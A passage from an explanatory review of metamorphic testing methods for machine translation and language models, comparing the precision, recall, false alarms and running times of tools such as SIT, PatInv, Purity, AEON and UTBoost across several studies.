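This is probably true, but the overlap figures exaggerate it. The tools can only find the same erroneous translation if they translate the same text, and the only text they all start from is the 200 original sentences. SIT can't find an error in a sentence that only PatInv generates, or in a noun phrase that only Purity extracts. Pinjia He and his colleagues note that the 14 errors found by Purity, SIT and TransRepair were all in translations of original sentences. A fairer test would count how many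 of those 200 sentences each tool showed were mistranslated.

Running time depends mainly on how much text the tools translate. For 100 sentences on Google, Purity took about 13 seconds, TransRepair about 14 and SIT more than six minutes. For the full test set, SIT translated about 86,000 words and Purity about 14,000, yet Purity found more errors. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, PatInv's word replacement took over 80 minutes per 100 sentences for Chinese on Google, while removal took under five. SIT took about 22 minutes in the same setting, more than three times as long as in the Purity paper, so times from different papers aren't comparable.

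### Why the headline totals cannot be ranked

The totals in the papers' abstracts suggest that PatInv found the most errors and SIT the fewest, but they count different things:

| Method | Google | Bing | What the numbers count | Target languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIT | 64 | 70 | Correct issues, at most one per original sentence | Chinese |
| PatInv | 308 | 223 | Erroneous translations | Hindi and Chinese |
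| Purity | 123 | 142 | Erroneous translations, including those of phrases | Chinese |

SIT's score for each translator could not exceed 200, however many errors it found. PatInv had no such limit and could find errors in two languages.

The comparison of all four tools counts only erroneous Chinese translations, which removes these differences, but the totals still depend on how many variants each tool makes. If a translator ignores the verb in "The South has emerged as a hub", every unsuitable verb that BERT supplies can produce another erroneous translation, and PatInv counts each one. Purity can likewise count one mistranslated name several times, once in the phrase and again in each longer text that contains it. Neither paper groups the translations by underlying mistake, so these totals don't show how many separate faults each tool found.

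## Independent re-tests and the move to language models, 2022 to 2026

A developer learns nothing about a translator from a test sentence that makes no sense. Pinjia He and his co-authors had traced some of SIT's and PatInv's false alarms to odd sentences that BERT produced. By 2022, He was at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, where he helped measure the same problem in tests of other language software.

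### Scoring the test sentences

In *AEON*, Huang, He and colleagues (2022) examined four programs that change words in a labelled text and keep the original label. If such a program removes "not" from "I do not like the movie", the sentence becomes positive but is still labelled negative. A classifier that correctly answers "positive" then appears to have made an error.

The four programs produced 8,000 tests from five datasets, and 3,262 of them appeared to reveal errors. Huang and colleagues had crowd workers judge 500 of these, with three workers for each test. In 44% of cases the workers disagreed with the label, so the apparent error was a false alarm. The change altered the meaning in 71% of the tests, made the text unnatural in 57%, and did neither in 15%.

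AEON filters such tests with two scores. For the meaning score, it takes each changed word with the two words on either side and uses BERT to turn them into lists of numbers that depend on the context. It then measures the cosine similarity between each of these stretches and the same stretch of the original text:

meaning = 0.1 × (lowest similarity of any stretch) + 0.2 × (average similarity of the stretches) + 0.7 × (similarity of the whole texts)

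Without the stretches, changing one word would hardly affect a long text's score. The context helps with words like "charged" and "indicted", which are synonyms in a courtroom but not in a question about an iPhone's battery.

For the naturalness score, AEON hides each word in turn and looks up the probability that BERT assigns to it. The score gives the lowest probability a weight of 0.6 and the average a weight of 0.4. In one test, "terrible" had replaced "powerful" in a film review labelled positive. The new sentence scored 0.22 for naturalness, just above the cut-off of 0.21, but its meaning score of 0.58 was below the cut-off of 0.87, so AEON discarded it.

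Filtering reduced the share of false alarms from 44% to 26%. The gain on new text would probably be smaller, because Huang and colleagues seem to have chosen the weights and cut-offs using the same labelled tests. They also don't say how many real errors the filter discarded.

The AEON paper does not try AEON on SIT, PatInv or Purity. SIT would need only the naturalness score, since replacing "smart" with "tall" changes the meaning but is still a fair test. PatInv would need the meaning filter in reverse, to discard pairs that are too similar in meaning. Purity would gain little from either score because its text comes from published articles.

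### Five methods on the translators of February 2023

Xie and colleagues did the fullest independent check, re-running SIT, PatInv and Purity to compare them with their own method. They also included two other methods, CAT and CIT. CAT, a successor to TransRepair, considers context when it picks replacement words. CIT inserts an optional phrase such as "therefore" and checks that the new translation keeps the structure of the original one.

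The researchers started with 600 English and 600 Chinese sentences, and each method made one modified version of each sentence. They then removed unsuitable pairs by hand, which left 175 English pairs for SIT, 274 for PatInv and 456 for Purity. On 28 February 2023 they collected translations from Google, Bing and the Chinese service Youdao. A developer using SIT would not have this manual filtering, so its precision would be lower in practice than in this study.

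Two people who know both languages then labelled every pair, including those that no method reported. They counted a pair only if its translations were inconsistent with each other, for example because an unchanged word had taken on a different meaning. In He's papers, by contrast, an unrelated error in one translation was enough for a SIT or Purity report to count as correct.

The table shows total counts across the three translators. Recall here is the share of violating pairs that a method reported. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, and is high only if both are high. The last column gives the F1 of Xie and colleagues' own comparison method on the same pairs.

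| Method | Direction | Pairs with a violation | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with word closures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIT | English to Chinese | 19% | 40% | 53% | 46% | 70% |
| SIT | Chinese to English | 16% | 31% | 72% | 44% | 68% |
| Purity | English to Chinese | 17% | 48% | 83% | 61% | 70% |
| Purity | Chinese to English | 12% | 32% | 64% | 43% | 70% |
| PatInv | English to Chinese | 17% | No reports | 0% | 0% | 69% |
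| PatInv | Chinese to English | 23% | No reports | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| CAT | English to Chinese | 12% | 46% | 58% | 51% | 71% |
| CAT | Chinese to English | 14% | 41% | 73% | 53% | 65% |
| CIT | English to Chinese | 16% | 54% | 53% | 54% | 68% |
| CIT | Chinese to English | 18% | 37% | 50% | 43% | 70% |

This provides the base rate missing from the original papers. For English to Chinese, a randomly chosen SIT pair would contain a violation 19% of the time, while SIT's reports contained one 40% of the time. Purity's reports contained violations nearly three times as often as random choice would. These ratios somewhat overstate the methods' performance, because Xie and colleagues set each method's distance threshold to the value that gave its best F1 on these same pairs.

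The result is compatible with the earlier estimate that SIT selects mistranslated sentences no better than chance. That estimate included every translation error, even those that occur in both translations and so create no inconsistency to detect. SIT does seem to find inconsistent translations, but it found only 7 of 26 violations on Bing, compared with 29 of 39 on Youdao.

PatInv's recall of zero is partly due to how errors were defined. The replaced word was translated differently in every pair, so no pair violated PatInv's relation. Xie and colleagues also counted changes in the translation of the other words, which PatInv does not check.

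The lack of reports may also mean that the translators had improved. In 2020, PatInv's word replacement found 365 correctly reported Chinese issues in roughly 48,000 pairs of translations. At that rate, it would have found about four among the English pairs from Google and Bing here. Finding none is weak evidence of progress, especially as the pairs were selected differently.

Xie and colleagues did not run the version of PatInv that removes words, but *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* ran it on 1,200 news sentences. This version of PatInv reported 1,025 fewer issues than that paper's own tool on Google and 949 fewer on Bing.

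### Why the methods fail, and what linking fragments changes

Xie and colleagues explain SIT's mistakes on Google's English-to-Chinese translations from a small number of cases. Of the 17 violations SIT missed, 9 involved translations with the same structure and 7 were too small to affect a comparison of whole sentences. In one pair, "interior secretary" replaced "treasury secretary". Google translated "taking down listing" as "removed from shelves" in one sentence and "delete list" in the other, and added "the U.S." to one of them. The parses differed by only 2, so SIT reported no violation.

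Synonyms again caused most of Purity's false alarms (67 of 76). Purity missed 14 violations, 6 of them because its loose matching ignores extra words in the longer translation.

To avoid these problems, Xie and colleagues kept each method's way of making sentences but changed how the translations are compared. Their program uses an existing alignment tool to link source words to their translations, and adds some links that the tool misses. It also links the words that the two source sentences share. Each group of linked words is a "word closure", which normally contains a piece of source text and the corresponding piece of each translation.

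The program then compares the meanings of the two translated pieces, using a synonym database and BERT. If they are not similar by either measure, it reports a violation. It also tries to pair up the remaining words and reports any left unpaired. In the "treasury secretary" example, it detects the two renderings of "taking down" and the extra "the U.S."

According to Xie and colleagues, this raised F1 by 29.9% on average. The figure is in percentage points, averaged over 30 comparisons (five methods, three translators and two directions). For instance, SIT's F1 on Google for English to Chinese rose from 43.2% to 71.8%, a gain of 28.6 points, or 66% in relative terms. PatInv inflates the average because its F1 starts at zero in every comparison. Without PatInv, the average gain is about 20 points.

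That is still a large improvement, though Xie and colleagues also tuned their own threshold on the test pairs. For Purity's English pairs, the gain came entirely from precision, and recall fell from 83% to 79%. The program still makes mistakes about meaning, such as treating "in the eyes of" and "been seen by" as different, and the Chinese words for "mink" and "mink fur" as the same.

### He's later testing tools

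Pinjia He and his students reused much of SIT to test named-entity recognition, which finds names in a text and labels them as people, organisations or places. *Automated Testing and Improvement of Named Entity Recognition Systems* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a tool called TIN. It replaces verbs and adjectives the way SIT does, and the names should then keep their labels. TIN also turns statements into questions and swaps names of the same type, such as two companies in a list.

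Yu and colleagues checked 784 of TIN's reports on two open models and the commercial services of Amazon and Microsoft, and 702 contained a real error. This 90% precision is well above SIT's, probably because labels are much easier to compare than translations. Labels have no synonyms, and TIN doesn't need a parser for the output.

The relation can be exact in other software. Pinjia He's *Selected/Recent Publications* list includes a 2024 paper on testing graph databases by rewriting queries in equivalent forms. Equivalent queries must return the same data, so a difference proves a fault, as with the sine function. The list also includes work on jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a language model to ignore its safety training.

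*Retromorphic Testing* (2023), which He co-wrote, offers another way around the oracle problem. It uses a second program to convert the output back into the original kind of data, so the tester can compare it with the input. For an English-to-Chinese translator, the second program could translate the Chinese back into English. A mismatch may come from an error in the second program, and He and his co-authors acknowledge that the method depends heavily on that program.

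Two later papers reuse parts of the approach without its metamorphic relations. *LogicAsker* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) built questions from the rules of formal logic, and the language models of the time failed 29% to 90% of them. As in He's translation papers, the team then used the failures as training material, which improved GPT-4o's logical reasoning by up to 5%.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests code written by AI. In SWE-Bench, a benchmark for coding agents, an agent tries to fix a real fault in a software project, and a set of tests is run on the result. UTBoost uses GPT-4o to write extra tests T and runs them on two versions of the project, P with the human programmer's fix and P′ with the agent's. Both versions should produce the same results, P(T) = P′(T). This is intramorphic testing, which Manuel Rigger developed with Zhendong Su, He's co-author on all three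 translation methods.

In one task, a function had to handle missing data in x and y. The original test covered only data missing from both. UTBoost added a case with data missing only from x, and the agent's program crashed. Across two versions of the benchmark, Yu and colleagues found 345 faulty fixes that had counted as passes, some because of errors in how SWE-Bench processed its test logs. Unlike SIT, UTBoost can use a human fix as a reference.

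### Metamorphic testing of language models

A language model can translate, answer questions and classify text, so metamorphic relations from many kinds of software apply to it. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, screened 1,024 papers and collected 191 relations from 44 of them. The 24 relations for translation include those of SIT, PatInv and Purity.

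Cho and colleagues did not test translation, and none of those three is among the 36 relations they ran. At least one of the 36, which replaces letters with special symbols, comes from a 2023 paper on content-moderation software that He co-wrote. Ten others, such as deleting characters or substituting synonyms, appear in METAL, an earlier framework for testing language models. Many of the rest come from studies of question answering and sentiment analysis.

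Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. In one test, GPT-4 correctly answered that it was unclear from a text whether a man was performing, but after a paraphrase it answered that he was. On average, the outputs violated the relation in 18% of tests: 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama and 21% for Hermes. All three models date from 2023 or 2024, and current ones are much more capable.

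The rate ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the relation. The highest rate came from swapping the order of two people or things and asking how they are related, which should reverse the answer, for example from "parent" to "child".

The team read 967 violations (937 according to the paper's introduction) to see how many were real errors. According to the results section, 62% were. The introduction gives a figure of "around 60%", but it is unclear whether this is the share of real errors or of false alarms. Multiplying the 18% violation rate by 62% gives a true failure rate of roughly 11%, but this is only an estimate because the sample gave equal weight to every combination of model, task and relation.

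The most common cause of false alarms was a change that altered the input too much or too little, as when a misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile. Other false alarms came from how the program compared outputs. Its BERT-based similarity score often rated two answers as different when both meant "unknown". The program also treated "son" and "successor" as contradictory descriptions of Charles II's relation to Charles I, although both are right.

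The datasets included correct answers, so Cho and colleagues could also check which errors the relations missed. The model answered the original input incorrectly in about 37% of tests, and only about a quarter of those violated the relation. The 37% is probably too high, because it counts correct answers as wrong if their wording differs from the label, but a low detection rate is expected when wrong answers stay the same after the input changes.

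Language models are harder to test because they can give different answers to the same input. Cho and colleagues repeated every failed test until they had ten runs of each. Only 28% of these tests failed every time, and 38% failed in at most half of the runs. They conclude that randomness is not a major concern, which seems too generous when more than a third of the failures are this unstable.

The same randomness would affect tests of a language model with SIT or Purity, since two translations of the same sentence could differ by more than the distance threshold. A tester could first translate the original sentence several times, then report a modified sentence only if its translation differs from those translations more than they differ from each other.

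By 2026 researchers were using metamorphic testing to look for many other failures in language models. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) covers work on invented facts, social bias and faulty database queries. In *Safety Evaluation for Large Language Models with Metamorphic Testing* (2026), Xing, Huang and Zhao use the method to look for harmful output.

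Faults remain harder to repair than to detect. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an overview from Cho's group, points out that a failed test of a conventional program leads to a particular place in the code. With a language model, the cause may lie in billions of parameters and in training data the tester has never seen. A company that rents the model can change the prompt or filter the output, but it can't correct the underlying fault.
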